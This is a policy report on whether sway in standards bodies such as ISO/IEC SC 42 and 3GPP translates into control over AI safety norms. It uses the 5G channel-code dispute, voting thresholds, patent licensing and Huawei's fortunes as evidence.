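# Does Influence in Technical Standards Bodies Give Control over AI Safety Norms?

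## Standards bodies and the claim about their power

A technical standard is an agreed document that specifies how to make a product, run a process or carry out a test. Shipping containers stack on vessels because their makers work to common dimensions, and a laptop connects to Wi-Fi in both the United States and Japan because network equipment in both countries follows the same specification. Engineers and other experts write these documents in committees. A standards body is an organisation whose members draft and approve standards, which it then publishes. The formal definition in Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), requires consensus and approval by "a recognized body". The wording comes from a guide by ISO (2004), the International Organization for Standardization, which confirmed the guide as current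 in February 2026. The definition does not make a standard binding, and companies may ignore one unless a law, a contract or the market gives them a reason to follow it.

For a long time foreign-policy specialists ignored this work too. That changed around 2019, according to Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. US policymakers noticed the growing role of Chinese companies in the committees, especially in 5G, and began to treat standards as a field of competition between states. The argument has since spread to AI, with the added claim that the country that leads in the committees will also decide what counts as safe.

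### Three kinds of standard

Electropedia's *interface standard* (2013) defines an interface standard as one that concerns the compatibility of products "at their points of interconnection". Mobile networks are the clearest example. 3GPP, a partnership of regional telecom bodies, writes the specifications for their radio access, core network and services, so that one company's handset works with another's base station. A phone that departs from the specifications on an essential point cannot connect. Each user also gains when others adopt the same standard, because there are more people to call and more suppliers to buy from.

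Test-method standards specify how to measure something. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, applies an existing family of software-testing standards to AI systems (ISO, 2025). Testers choose test practices and techniques based on the risks that a system and its development carry. Such a standard can help two laboratories get comparable results without specifying what result is good enough. Electropedia's definition of *testing standard* (2013) covers test methods and related matters such as sampling, statistics and the order of tests, but it does not require a pass mark, so a regulator or customer may have to set one.

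Management-system standards concern how an organisation runs its processes. The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO (2023) describes as the first of its kind in the world. An organisation that adopts it sets policies and objectives for its use or development of AI, sets up procedures to meet them, and repeatedly checks and corrects those procedures. ISO explains that the standard works across the whole organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Two developers could therefore both conform and release models that behave very differently. Neither developer needs the other to conform, since a chatbot from a company without the certificate runs just as well.

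### Who votes

In ISO and the IEC, each country votes through its national standards body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) or the Standardization Administration of China. The two organisations do their AI work in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), set up in 2017. ANSI provides the secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab, also an American nominee, as chair until the end of 2027, but lower posts are spread widely. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists heads of the five numbered working groups from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. Outside organisations, including the OECD, the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, take part as liaisons without a vote.

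The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has 194 member states and, by its own count, more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. Only the states may vote, and they hardly ever do. In *Decision-making and collaboration in ITU-T*, ITU counsellor Campos (2022) recalled that the first formal vote in over 25 years of attending had happened only recently. ITU-T is the arm that writes the union's standards, called Recommendations. Governments have the final decision on Recommendations with policy or regulatory implications, while companies participate fully in approving the rest. Companies' support also matters in practice because, according to Campos, non-binding specifications need "buy-in from stakeholders".

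Companies hold the seats in 3GPP. Its partners are seven regional and national bodies, one each from Europe, the United States, South Korea, China and India and two from Japan. ETSI's *Membership of 3GPP* explains that a company belonging to any of these bodies can become an Individual Member. Under the working procedures of 3GPP (2024), such members act "in their own right". 3GPP involves about 2,000 delegates, 140 meetings and 100,000 contribution documents a year, according to ETSI's *Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP)*. Members' formal independence does not guarantee that they act alone. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese participants in two telecom-standards meetings had orders to vote for a proposal from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. Companies also work together on specifications in industry consortia such as the O-RAN Alliance,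 which works on mobile radio equipment that operators can assemble from several suppliers' parts.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards associations that work together, have 43 national bodies from 34 countries as members. Only national members can vote in CEN's General Assembly, so the United States and China have no vote there (CEN-CENELEC, *structure and governance*). When a European standard is published, every national body must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard of its own. Companies don't have to follow it, but CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization* estimates that around 30 percent of European standards were developed at the European Commission's request, and many of these give products that follow them a presumption of conformity with EU law. Outsiders still have an indirect route to influence, because CEN cooperates with ISO under the treaty-like Vienna Agreement,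 and SC 42 has set up a group to work with JTC 21, the CEN-CENELEC committee that drafts standards in support of the EU AI Act.

### The claim and its critics

The belief that these committees confer power contains two separate claims. The first is that leading in standards makes a country a leader in technology. The second is that it lets the country set safety norms, meaning the rules about safe AI that developers actually follow, whether or not they are law.

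Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that setting standards rather than following them can "solidify a country's technological leadership" and keep its companies ahead in world markets. They also warn that Chinese rules for AI carry the Communist Party's political preferences. Their example is a safety benchmark whose "content safety" category covers territorial sovereignty and major national policies. It comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under a Chinese ministry. If an international committee adopted a similar benchmark, a model could fail a safety test because of how it described a disputed border.

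They also expect cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to entrench Chinese standards simply because so many people use the models. That may well happen, but it would be an effect of market share rather than of committee work, and more American seats in SC 42 would do little to prevent it.

Chinese policy sounds more modest in the phrases that Western analysts quote. In a 2021 outline for national standards development, the central government called standards a tool to "promote industry optimization and upgrading". It wanted 85 percent of domestic standards to align with international ones, a target that Sheehan and Feldgoise consider unrealistic. The plan that caused most alarm abroad was China Standards 2035. In *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination*, a guest article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Wilson says the plan aims to turn more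 Chinese standards into international ones and to lead the international bodies. Wilson also reports that US officials are increasingly concerned about the plan and the number of Chinese participants. The result is what Sheehan and Feldgoise call Washington's "master narrative", that China is taking over the standards bodies and manipulating them to dominate global technology.

Companies make a related argument about themselves. *Assessing 5G technology leadership*, by the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson, calls contribution to 3GPP "one of the strongest objective indications of technology leadership". Ericsson measures it by approved contributions, impact on the specifications, quality of contributions and chair positions. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, since it uses the same page to present itself as a leader in Open RAN. The bigger problem is that contribution can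 indicate leadership without causing it. A firm with a strong research laboratory will write good proposals and sell good equipment, even if its place in the committee brings it no advantage. The political claim is right only if some of the firm's market success comes from its success in the committee.

Wilson doubts that influence in standards bodies gives such control. He argues that the Chinese government pays companies by the number of contributions they make, but committees reject weak ones and "numbers alone don't lead to market dominance", because new technology starts with research and skilled people. He also writes that international standards "are not required rules, laws, or even norms". (Wilson was a policy director at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, so his view is not disinterested either.) Sheehan and Feldgoise think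 the master narrative "fundamentally misunderstands what international technical standards do". They argue that a bad standard has to be passed and then adopted, and that in most cases industry will ignore it. They also reviewed fifteen submissions from American private-sector organisations to a US government inquiry in 2021. One described undue Chinese influence, and two more asserted that the concern existed. They treat the result as tentative, because companies may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China or an overreaction in Washington.

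Much of this answers the charge that China cheats, but a country could gain power through standards without breaking any rules. It could earn patent revenue, raise the cost of switching to other suppliers, or build its values into technical parameters. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that some scholars worry about this. They also concede that companies would find it hard to depart from the industry consensus on 5G, even if it is voluntary, because telecom equipment has to interoperate.

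That concession largely shows where the two sides disagree. Wilson's "or even norms" is too sweeping for interface standards, which can bind a company in practice without any law behind them. But the best evidence on the other side comes from mobile networks, and it does not automatically apply to a management-system standard that a developer can ignore without breaking its product.

### From influence to control

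In this report, influence means a share in writing the text of a standard, and control means being able to change what others do against their preference. Seats, proposals and votes measure influence at best. If a laboratory persuades SC 42 to adopt a testing procedure that every other laboratory already uses, it has influenced the text without changing what any laboratory does.

Control can also arise without influence in an international committee. Chinese railway companies often require Chinese standards in the funding packages they offer to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The buyer may then depend on Chinese firms for maintenance. The leverage comes from the loan and the equipment. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases beyond a handful of railways.

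For influence to turn into control, five things have to hold, and one failure is enough to break the connection for a given standard.

1. A proposal enters the text. Counts of submissions show little, given the subsidies and the number that committees reject. Evidence against this step would be a member with many seats and filings but few accepted passages, or a text that compromise has altered until it no longer serves the member who proposed it. A committee may also publish competing options and let buyers choose, as ISO's committee on shipping containers did. Approval thresholds differ between bodies, so a failure in one does not show that the same member would fail in another.

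2. The text brings its author an advantage. For a company this can be a head start over rivals, or royalties on standard-essential patents, which anyone following the standard must use and so must license. A government concerned with safety would look for something else: a text that obliges foreign developers to change their practices while its own carry on as before. Leading contributors that lose market share would count against this step, and so would rivals that profit from the standard as much as its authors do. So would a safety requirement so loose that every developer already meets it.

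3. Law or the market makes others adopt it. The plainest contrary evidence is a published standard with few users. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, many commercial actors have stopped taking part in ITU-T or following its standards, because they distrust procedures that let geopolitics drive decisions. Wide adoption is weaker evidence in favour than it looks. If companies wanted a common method anyway and would have accepted anyone's, the author of the text has done them a service and has no hold over them.

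4. Adopters carry it out. With an interface standard, failure tends to show quickly, because the product does not connect. A company that writes an AI risk policy and then disregards it may go unnoticed until an auditor looks closely. The evidence to look for is therefore conduct: certified companies that behave just as they did before, or no differently from similar companies without a certificate, and optional protections that operators leave switched off.

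5. The result lasts. Wilson expects little permanence, since companies choose the standards that suit their products and those change with the technology. 3GPP prepares several new releases at a time, which gives members repeated chances to revise what others wrote. It also tries to keep each release compatible with older and newer ones, though, so early choices can survive in later equipment. Cheap exit would count against this step: users who move to an alternative soon after publication and lose no customers by it. Long use does not settle the matter in the other direction. Lock-in means that leaving a standard costs each user more than staying even if a better one exists, and people also keep standards because they like them.

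## How a member gets its proposal into a standard

Members of a standards committee propose rival solutions to a common problem, and the committee works on a shared draft until the opponents give way or lose a vote. It rarely votes on one member's text unchanged. The rules for this process differ between bodies and determine how many allies a member needs.

### From company paper to 3GPP specification

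In 3GPP, a large new feature usually starts with a study item, in which a working group examines what is technically possible and writes a report. A work item follows, which produces the specification. Under the procedures in force since 13 January 2026, 3GPP requires at least four Individual Members to support each new work item by name and expects them to help with the drafting, so a company with a single membership needs three others to join it. A plenary called a technical specification group approves the item. Companies then send written contributions to a working group, where delegates debate, merge and amend them. The agreed draft goes back to the plenary for approval, and the seven regional partners convert the result into their own standards. WhatTheSpec's *How standards actually get made* explains that any technical change after that needs a change request, which any member may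 raise.

At each level the delegates look for consensus, which means that no important part of the interests concerned maintains its opposition on a substantive issue. If they don't reach it, the chair can call a vote. A proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, so 30 votes out of 100 can block it. Because the quorum is only 30 percent, a working group with 200 eligible voters could hold a valid ballot with just 60 of them, and 18 voters, or 9 percent of those eligible, could defeat the proposal.

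Large companies often hold several memberships through subsidiaries. Since 2024 the rules have limited each corporate group to 16 votes, with no more than eight through any one regional partner. A group with 16 votes can still block a proposal alone in a ballot of 55 votes or fewer, and two such groups can block one together in a ballot of up to 110.

When there are two rival options, the chair splits the choice into separate yes-or-no questions and decides which to ask first. Suppose 60 percent of members want one option, 40 percent want the other, and nobody will accept their second choice. Both questions fail, and the group has to find a compromise or adopt neither. If a small minority holds out against a large majority, the chair can declare a "working agreement" and let work continue. But any organisation may challenge the agreement, and unless it then wins 71 percent of the vote, the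 group must undo the changes it made under it.

### From proposal to international standard in ISO and the IEC

Rossi (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the date when one set of rules would take effect for both ISO and IEC, in an official letter titled *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. The ISO/IEC (2026) Directives also replace the separate supplement for JTC 1, the parent of the AI committee SC 42.

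A national body, a committee's secretariat or certain liaison organisations can propose a new standard. The proposer nominates a project leader and should supply a first draft, or at least an outline. The committee's active member countries, known as P-members, normally have 12 weeks to vote, and two-thirds of those voting must agree. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of the countries in favour must also nominate experts, so a proposal can win the vote and still fail because too few countries will work on it.

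The experts write a working draft, which goes to the countries as a committee draft. The countries have at least eight weeks to comment, and the text may go through several rounds. The chair normally judges whether the P-members have reached consensus, without a vote. Every national body, including those outside the committee, then has 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee then makes technical changes, the revised text usually faces a six-week vote on a final draft, under the same two conditions. If it makes none, the text goes straight to publication.

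The table assumes that 30 members vote and, for ISO/IEC, that all of them are P-members.

| Decision | Needed to pass | Votes against that block it |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP formal vote | 71% in favour | 9 |
| ISO/IEC new proposal | Two-thirds in favour | 11 |
| ISO/IEC enquiry or final draft | Two-thirds of P-members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | 8 |

ISO/IEC rules make it far easier to keep something out of a standard than to get it in, although a negative vote on a draft counts only if the country gives technical reasons. Suppose a country wants an AI safety benchmark to include a politically contested category. If 30 countries vote, it needs 23 votes in favor, and eight votes against are enough to block it. Opponents can also try to delay the project, because ISO/IEC cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible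 extension of up to a year. Strict safety requirements face the same voting threshold, so a government with many allies in a committee might still fail to pass one if eight countries think it would burden their companies.

### What chairs, secretariats and editors can do

An ISO or IEC committee chair has no vote and may not act as a national delegate in the same committee. The chair's power comes from judging consensus. If a country objects, the committee's leadership decides whether an important part of the concerned interests shares the objection. Even then, according to ISO/IEC, sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". Countries have some protection against a biased chair, because a draft must go to a meeting if two P-members disagree with how the leadership wants to take it forward.

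The secretariat is a national body that runs the committee's administration. It draws up agendas, prepares drafts, compiles comments and nominates the chair, and it must do all of this without favouring its own country. A convenor leads a working group and can serve any number of three-year terms, but the group works by consensus and can only make recommendations to the committee. A project editor has to follow the group's instructions. The editor's wording may survive because nobody objects to it, but other countries could still comment on and vote against a requirement that harmed them.

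Chairs in 3GPP have more discretion, since they word the questions, choose the order of options and decide when to call a vote. A member can appeal against a ruling, but the ruling stands in the meantime. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, by Baron and Kanevskaia, describes chairs as volunteers who can sometimes delay or stall a discussion and whose employers often have a direct stake in the outcome. The chapter cites the *Hydrolevel* case, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1982. Two leaders of a boiler-code subcommittee, one of them an executive at a competitor, had helped produce an official letter that cast doubt on the safety of Hydrolevel's product. The competitor used the letter to discourage customers. The two leaders had real power over a safety question, but it came from interpreting an existing standard, and the courts held the standards body liable.

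### Who holds the posts

The Chinese share of chairs and vice-chairs in 3GPP rose from 17 percent in 2012 to 19 percent in 2017 and 36 percent in 2021, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. By October 2021 Chinese organisations held 20 posts, American ones 12 and South Korean ones seven. China had 185 of the 764 members, or 24 percent, so its share of the posts was larger than its share of the membership.

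Baron and Kanevskaia reach a different result by comparing working-group chairs with the people who attend meetings. In 3GPP and two other bodies, Chinese participants had a smaller share of the chairs than of the attendance, and Western participants were still a large majority. Both findings can be true, because SESEC's figures include vice-chairs and are harder to compare with attendance, as one member may send a single delegate and another fifty. Huawei stands out in both sets of figures, but so do its rivals, since large companies generally hold more chairs than their attendance would suggest. The best predictor of becoming a chair is previous experience in the organisation, and Huawei has hired far more people with such experience than any other company. Its number of chairs may therefore keep growing even if it gains no more control over the rules. 3GPP has since tightened those rules,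 and from 2025 no working group may have more than one elected leader from the same home region for over four years in a row, unless nobody else stands.

China held 21 secretariats and convenorships in ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024). But members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, still held 84 percent of the posts, and China held roughly 11 percent. In the IEC, China went from six secretariats in 2012 to 15 in 2024, compared with 38 for Germany and 27 for the United States. China has fewer posts than would be expected from its patents and scientific articles, while European countries have more.

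National totals also hide the role of companies. The United States Studies Centre points out that one multinational could pay for experts in several countries' delegations. It adds that measuring influence properly would require data on voting patterns or submission rates, which ISO and the IEC do not publish.

### Why counting contributions misleads

3GPP publishes its contributions, so analysts count them. RCR Wireless News' *Huawei, Ericsson, and Nokia are the most active companies contributing to 5G* presents figures from ABI Research, a market-research firm, for the groups whose work affects phones and other user equipment. Huawei made the most contributions, 43,753, of which 3GPP approved 15,266 (35 percent). Ericsson followed with 36,375, of which 3GPP approved 11,601 (32 percent). Rohde & Schwarz, which makes test equipment and is not considered the leader in 5G, got 80 percent of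 its 2,192 contributions approved, probably because they dealt with less contested matters.

The main problem with counting contributions is that they vary in importance. Early ones tend to matter more because later features build on them. Qualcomm's *Is 3GPP contribution counting an indicator of 5G leadership?* explains that one contribution may correct a typing error while another introduces the basic design of the radio link. Companies can also raise their counts by rewarding staff for each contribution, and some working groups have set caps to limit the volume. Qualcomm competes with Huawei and ranks lower on lists based on these counts, so it has a motive to dismiss them, but its argument is sound.

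Balazs Bertenyi of Nokia, who chaired 3GPP's radio plenary, says in Bell Labs' *5G Standards leadership* that companies want as many of their own ideas in the text as possible, and that a common way to settle a dispute is to add both proposals as options. Each company can then count a success, but the standard becomes harder to implement and buyers may never use one of the options. Counts of contributions to the ITU can also mislead. According to a study cited by the United States Studies Centre, Chinese companies' share of contributions to the ITU's telecommunications standards rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 55 percent in 2021, but many Western companies lost interest in the organisation during that period.

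### The choice of 5G channel codes

Radio signals pick up errors in transit. A channel code adds redundant bits so that the receiver can find and correct them, and the transmitter and receiver have to use the same code. In 2016, 3GPP had to choose codes for 5G mobile broadband from three candidate families.

3G and 4G already used turbo codes for data. Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes date from the early 1960s. Their decoders check many small groups of bits in parallel, which suits long blocks of data at high speed. The Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan published polar codes in 2009, and Huawei became their main industrial backer. A polar encoder combines bits so that some positions become very reliable and others nearly useless. It puts the message in the reliable positions and known values in the rest. The usual decoder works through the positions in sequence, which is a much greater drawback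 for long blocks than for short messages.

The working group had to choose codes for the data channel, which carries the user's traffic, often in long blocks, and the control channel, which carries short instructions about how that traffic moves. At a meeting in Gothenburg in August 2016, it postponed the choice for the data channel until October. In notes quoted in AccelerComm and others' *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), the chair asked companies for any missing details, "especially focusing on LDPC", so LDPC already seemed to be ahead.

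By the October meeting in Lisbon, the options were LDPC alone, polar alone, LDPC with turbo, and LDPC with polar. Samsung, Qualcomm and Nokia were among those backing LDPC alone. *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (AccelerComm and others, 2016), from a group that included Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC and Sony, warned of "significant risk" in polar codes, which had no commercial implementations yet. It also listed concerns about flexible LDPC designs, which helped the case for keeping turbo codes. Only Huawei voted for polar alone, according to TechNode (2018). Most Chinese manufacturers preferred LDPC with polar, but Lenovo chose LDPC alone. At about three in the morning, members chose LDPC for the long data blocks, those above 1,024 bits, and left the short blocks and the control channel for November.

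In the last round, in Reno, Nevada, polar codes also had to beat an older code from 4G for the control channel. Both sides cited simulations, with polar's supporters reporting a gain of 1.5 decibels at equal complexity and the other side claiming the best results for blocks of 10 to 100 bits. *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, a post on the Chinese engineering blog 阿米尔C, lists ZTE, China Mobile, China Telecom, OPPO and Xiaomi among the companies behind Huawei's proposal and says that foreign companies supported it too. WIRED's *Huawei, 5G, and the Man Who Conquered Noise* (2020) recounts that, after a standoff into the early hours, the delegates gave all user data to LDPC and the control channel to polar codes. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by analysts who had attended the meetings, calls the result "an agreement of sorts".

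Huawei had won a place in the standard, and with it a claim to patents that every 5G phone would need, but it had not won the more valuable data channel. The 71 percent rule helps explain this outcome. Huawei's camp was too small to impose polar codes on everyone, but with most of the Chinese industry behind it, it may well have been large enough to block a settlement that left polar codes out. The outcome also made engineering sense, since each code went to the job that suited it better. Because both reasons lead to the same outcome, it is hard to say how much each mattered.

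The votes became a scandal in China eighteen months later, in May 2018, when details spread online and users attacked Lenovo for failing to support a Chinese company. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, responded with a public letter. Sixth Tone's *China's Tech Luminaries Back Lenovo Amid Public Backlash* reports his explanation that Lenovo had backed Qualcomm's proposal in the first round and Huawei's in the second. A China Daily commentary attributes the first vote to the technology and patents Lenovo already had, and the second to the wider interest of Chinese industry. Huawei confirmed that Lenovo had supported it in the second round. In China Policy's *global 5G standards*, Lenovo vice president Huang Ying says many other Chinese companies also supported LDPC.

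The critics' arithmetic was wrong, because if Huawei was alone in wanting polar codes for everything, the proposal would have fallen far short of 71 percent even with Lenovo's support. Accounts also differ on whether these were formal ballots or counts of which companies backed which paper. But the row gave Chinese companies a reason to consider how their next vote would look at home. In 2016 Lenovo had started from its own commercial interests, as 3GPP expects its members to do. A company that fears a boycott may vote differently, even without orders from the government.

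### Early information and commercial stakes

The political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe studied ISO and the IEC in *Setting International Standards* (2003). They argued that once countries accept a single international body as the place to settle a standard, the advantage goes to those who learn of new work early and can present a clear common position. Early drafts set the terms of the discussion, and latecomers have to persuade others to undo what they have agreed. Mattli and Büthe rejected the view that the strongest country gets the standard it wants, and also the view that engineers find the best solution whoever proposes it.

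National systems differ in how well they keep companies informed and represent their views. In most European countries, one recognised body passes news from the international committees to companies and carries their views back. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, which ANSI coordinates only loosely, so American companies may hear of a proposal late despite their country's economic power. Mattli and Büthe make this argument in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), drawing on a survey of American and European companies. The figures on ISO posts fit it fairly well, since European countries hold more posts than their patents would predict and the United States holds fewer. But the gap could have other causes, such as how much governments and companies spend on standards work.

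The channel-code decision supports part of the theory. Huawei had worked on polar codes for years before the meetings, so it arrived with a developed proposal and simulations to defend it. Huawei didn't have a strong position in the leadership, since China held under a fifth of the 3GPP posts at the time and its share rose to 36 percent only later. National organisation explains less of the result. Chinese companies were divided in Lisbon and more united in Reno, where Huawei did better, but in Reno they were also proposing polar codes for a job the codes did well. 3GPP is also a harder test for a theory about national bodies, because companies hold the votes and can follow the work themselves.

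*Standard Setting Committees* (2012), by the economist Timothy Simcoe, studies how long agreement takes at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It uses IETF records from 1993 to 2003, a period when production of standards slowed as the internet became a business. To separate the effect of commercialization from other causes, such as more complex technology, Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing them as standards. Greater commercial participation was associated with longer delays for the proposed standards in particular, which suggests that the companies were fighting over who would gain.

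In 3GPP the same kind of conflict caused little delay. The working group did not reach a complete decision in Lisbon but did so about five weeks later. The industry wanted 5G quickly, and companies on both sides stood to lose from a long delay. Their compromise made 5G equipment more complex, because it has to support two families of codes. One case cannot refute an average over many documents, but it suggests that a deadline can lead companies to compromise instead of delaying. The compromise also made the next round much less contentious. In a 2025 working paper on 6G, 3GPP lists the companies that consider polar codes a candidate for all but the shortest control messages. The list includes Huawei as well as Ericsson, LG and NEC, which had warned of the risks in 2016.

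## What leadership in 5G standards brought

Huawei made more contributions to the 5G negotiations than any rival and got polar codes adopted for the control channel. If a large share in a standard makes a company a technology leader, Huawei's results should show it. Huawei is also an unusually good test case because from 2019 the US government cut it off from advanced chips and several countries shut it out of their networks, but it kept its place in the standard.

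### How a proposal becomes an essential patent

A company usually applies for a patent before it presents an idea to a working group, because it can lose the right to a patent if it discloses the idea first. If 3GPP makes the idea a required part of the specification, the patent becomes standard-essential, and even phone makers that opposed the proposal need a licence.

In *HTC v. Ericsson* (2019), a US court described what patent owners must do in return under the rules of ETSI, the European partner in 3GPP. A member that owns an essential patent must declare it and state whether it will license it on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. A commitment to do so is a contract between the owner and ETSI, with the companies that use the standard as its beneficiaries.

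ETSI does not check whether a declared patent is essential. According to LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (2026), ETSI's database holds more than 500,000 declared 5G patents in over 100,000 families (groups of patents on the same invention in different countries). By October 2025, about 66,000 families contained granted patents that were still in force. Companies have good reasons to declare patents that may not be essential. Courts have restricted the enforcement of patents that owners declared late, so many companies now declare at the earliest stage, when a working group may still drop the feature or a patent office may narrow the claim. A long list also helps in royalty talks, which often start from a count of declared patents.

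A FRAND commitment takes away much of a patent owner's power. The owner can't keep the invention to itself, license it only to friendly companies or charge whatever a buyer with no alternative would pay. Courts may also set the price. MLex (2026) reports that in 2023 a court in Chongqing set worldwide royalty rates for Nokia's patents in a dispute with the Chinese phone maker OPPO. Owners keep some leverage against companies that refuse to pay, and LexisNexis notes that Brazilian courts have sometimes halted sales of devices until the two sides settled. Ericsson's *Global Licensing on FRAND terms* presents the system as a fair exchange in which everyone gets access and royalties fund further research.

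The commitment also limits what a patent owner could do for safety. Suppose a company held essential patents on a widely used AI interface and disapproved of a developer's testing. If the developer was willing to pay a fair rate, the company would break its commitment by refusing a licence. It could collect royalties but could not use the patents to make the developer test more carefully.

### Who leads in 5G patents

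LexisNexis ranks companies on three measures. The first counts declared 5G patent families with granted patents in force. The second, the Patent Asset Index, estimates a portfolio's strength from how often later patents cite it and how widely it applies geographically. The third counts technical contributions to 3GPP, excluding editorial changes. The patent figures cover declarations up to 31 October 2025.

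| Overall rank | Patent families | Patent Asset Index | Technical contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Huawei | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Qualcomm | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3. Samsung | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4. Ericsson | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 5. LG Electronics | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Huawei leads in size and activity, and Qualcomm leads in estimated value. LexisNexis cleans the data carefully, partly by comparing ETSI's records with those of 35 companies, but the cleaning only establishes who declared what. LexisNexis also sells the data, so it benefits when companies believe that small errors in a count can cost them millions.

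Other analysts rank different companies first. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* lists earlier rankings in which the law firm Bird & Bird put Ericsson first and PA Consulting put Nokia first. In 2022 the US Patent and Trademark Office found six companies at the top, with no clear leader. The order also changes with the version of the standard. Huawei leads in patents on Release 15, the first version of 5G, but is sixth for Release 18, where LG is first. The data therefore reasonably support the claim that Huawei leads in the number of 5G patents, but are much weaker evidence that it owns the most important inventions.

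### What one phone owes

Several patent owners publish their 5G rates, which can be used to estimate what a place in the standard is worth. The estimate can start with a phone that its maker sells for $442, the average price worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from Counterpoint Research in 每经网's *机构：全球智能手机平均售价创单季度历史最高水平* (2026).

Qualcomm charges 3.25 percent of a device's net selling price for its essential cellular patents. The fee applies only to the first $400 of the price, according to Wccftech's *Qualcomm Ready to Bury the Lawsuit Hatchet With Apple*, and the newsletter writer michael7924 (2026) still treated that limit as current in July in *Qualcomm’s Product Price Increase*. Ericsson asks for at most $5 per phone and as little as $2.50 for cheap ones, according to IPWatchdog's *Ericsson publishes FRAND licensing rates for 5G/NR* (2017). Nokia (2018) set a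 cap of €3, and Huawei's *Mobile Handset Licensing Program* has a cap of $2.50.

| Patent owner | Published 5G rate | Royalty on a $442 phone |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | 3.25% of the first $400 | $13.00 |
| Ericsson | Up to $5 | $5.00 |
| Nokia | Up to €3 | About $3.50 |
| Huawei | Up to $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Total | | About $24 |

The four royalties add up to about 5.4 percent of the price, and Huawei's share is less than 0.6 percent. Because the fees are flat or capped, they take a larger share of the price of a cheap phone. The royalties on a $150 phone would be about $13.40, or 9 percent, even with Ericsson's lower rate. The total leaves out many other patent owners. Stout (2022) found ten published 5G rates, none of them from Samsung or LG.

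Actual payments are probably well below the published rates, since large companies exchange licences and settle the difference. Huawei's own figures point the same way. Yicai Global's *Huawei's Patent Licensing Income Tops USD800 Million in 2025, VP Says* (2026) reports that more than 3.2 billion 5G devices had used its cellular patents by the end of 2025. At $2.50 each, they would have brought in $8 billion. But the total value of all Huawei's licensing deals, including those for Wi-Fi and video, is only a little over $6.9 billion. (Some of the devices may be Huawei's own, and others may fall under exchanges of licences, so this is a rough comparison.)

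Huawei earned about $800 million from licensing patents in 2025, or about 0.6 percent of the $127.5 billion in total revenue reported in Deccan Herald's *China's Huawei Technologies posts 2.2% growth in annual revenue*. That income would have covered less than 3 percent of the company's research and development budget. Huawei would have to license about 177 phones at its full rate to take in as much as it gets from selling one $442 phone.

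Licensing income does not follow the patent rankings either. IEEE ComSoc puts 2024 licensing income at about $630 million for Huawei, $1.57 billion for Ericsson, $2.3 billion for Nokia and $5.6 billion for Qualcomm. Huawei had the most patents but earned the least of the four. It started late, receiving its first licensing income in 2011, and as a large manufacturer it also has to pay for other companies' patents. By 2024 it had paid nearly three times as much in royalties as it had received.

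### Huawei after the export controls

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a government licence to supply it. New Huawei phones lost access to Google's apps. In 2020 the department extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and Huawei's main chip manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, stopped supplying it that September. Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, two months later.

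Huawei's revenue from its consumer business, most of it from phones, fell from about 483 billion yuan in 2020 to about 243 billion in 2021. Its total revenue fell 29 percent that year, according to The Standard's *Huawei posts 2.2 percent growth in annual revenue*. Total revenue had nearly recovered by 2025, at 881 billion yuan against a record 891 billion in 2020, but the consumer business still brought in only 344.5 billion.

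Huawei lost network customers too. Australia barred it from 5G networks in 2018. In 2020 the United Kingdom told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Sweden, Ericsson's home country, excluded Huawei from new 5G networks the same year. Even so, the market-research firm Dell'Oro Group estimated that Huawei had about 30 percent of the world market for telecom equipment in 2023, more than any other supplier, with much of that business in China.

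Huawei depends on its home market for most of its revenue, with China providing 616 billion yuan, or 70 percent, in 2025, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%*. Europe, the Middle East and Africa provided 161 billion and the Americas 37 billion. But Huawei has not lost every foreign market, since its revenue in the rest of Asia and the Pacific grew by almost 16 percent. These figures cover everything Huawei sells, so they are only a rough guide to its position in networks.

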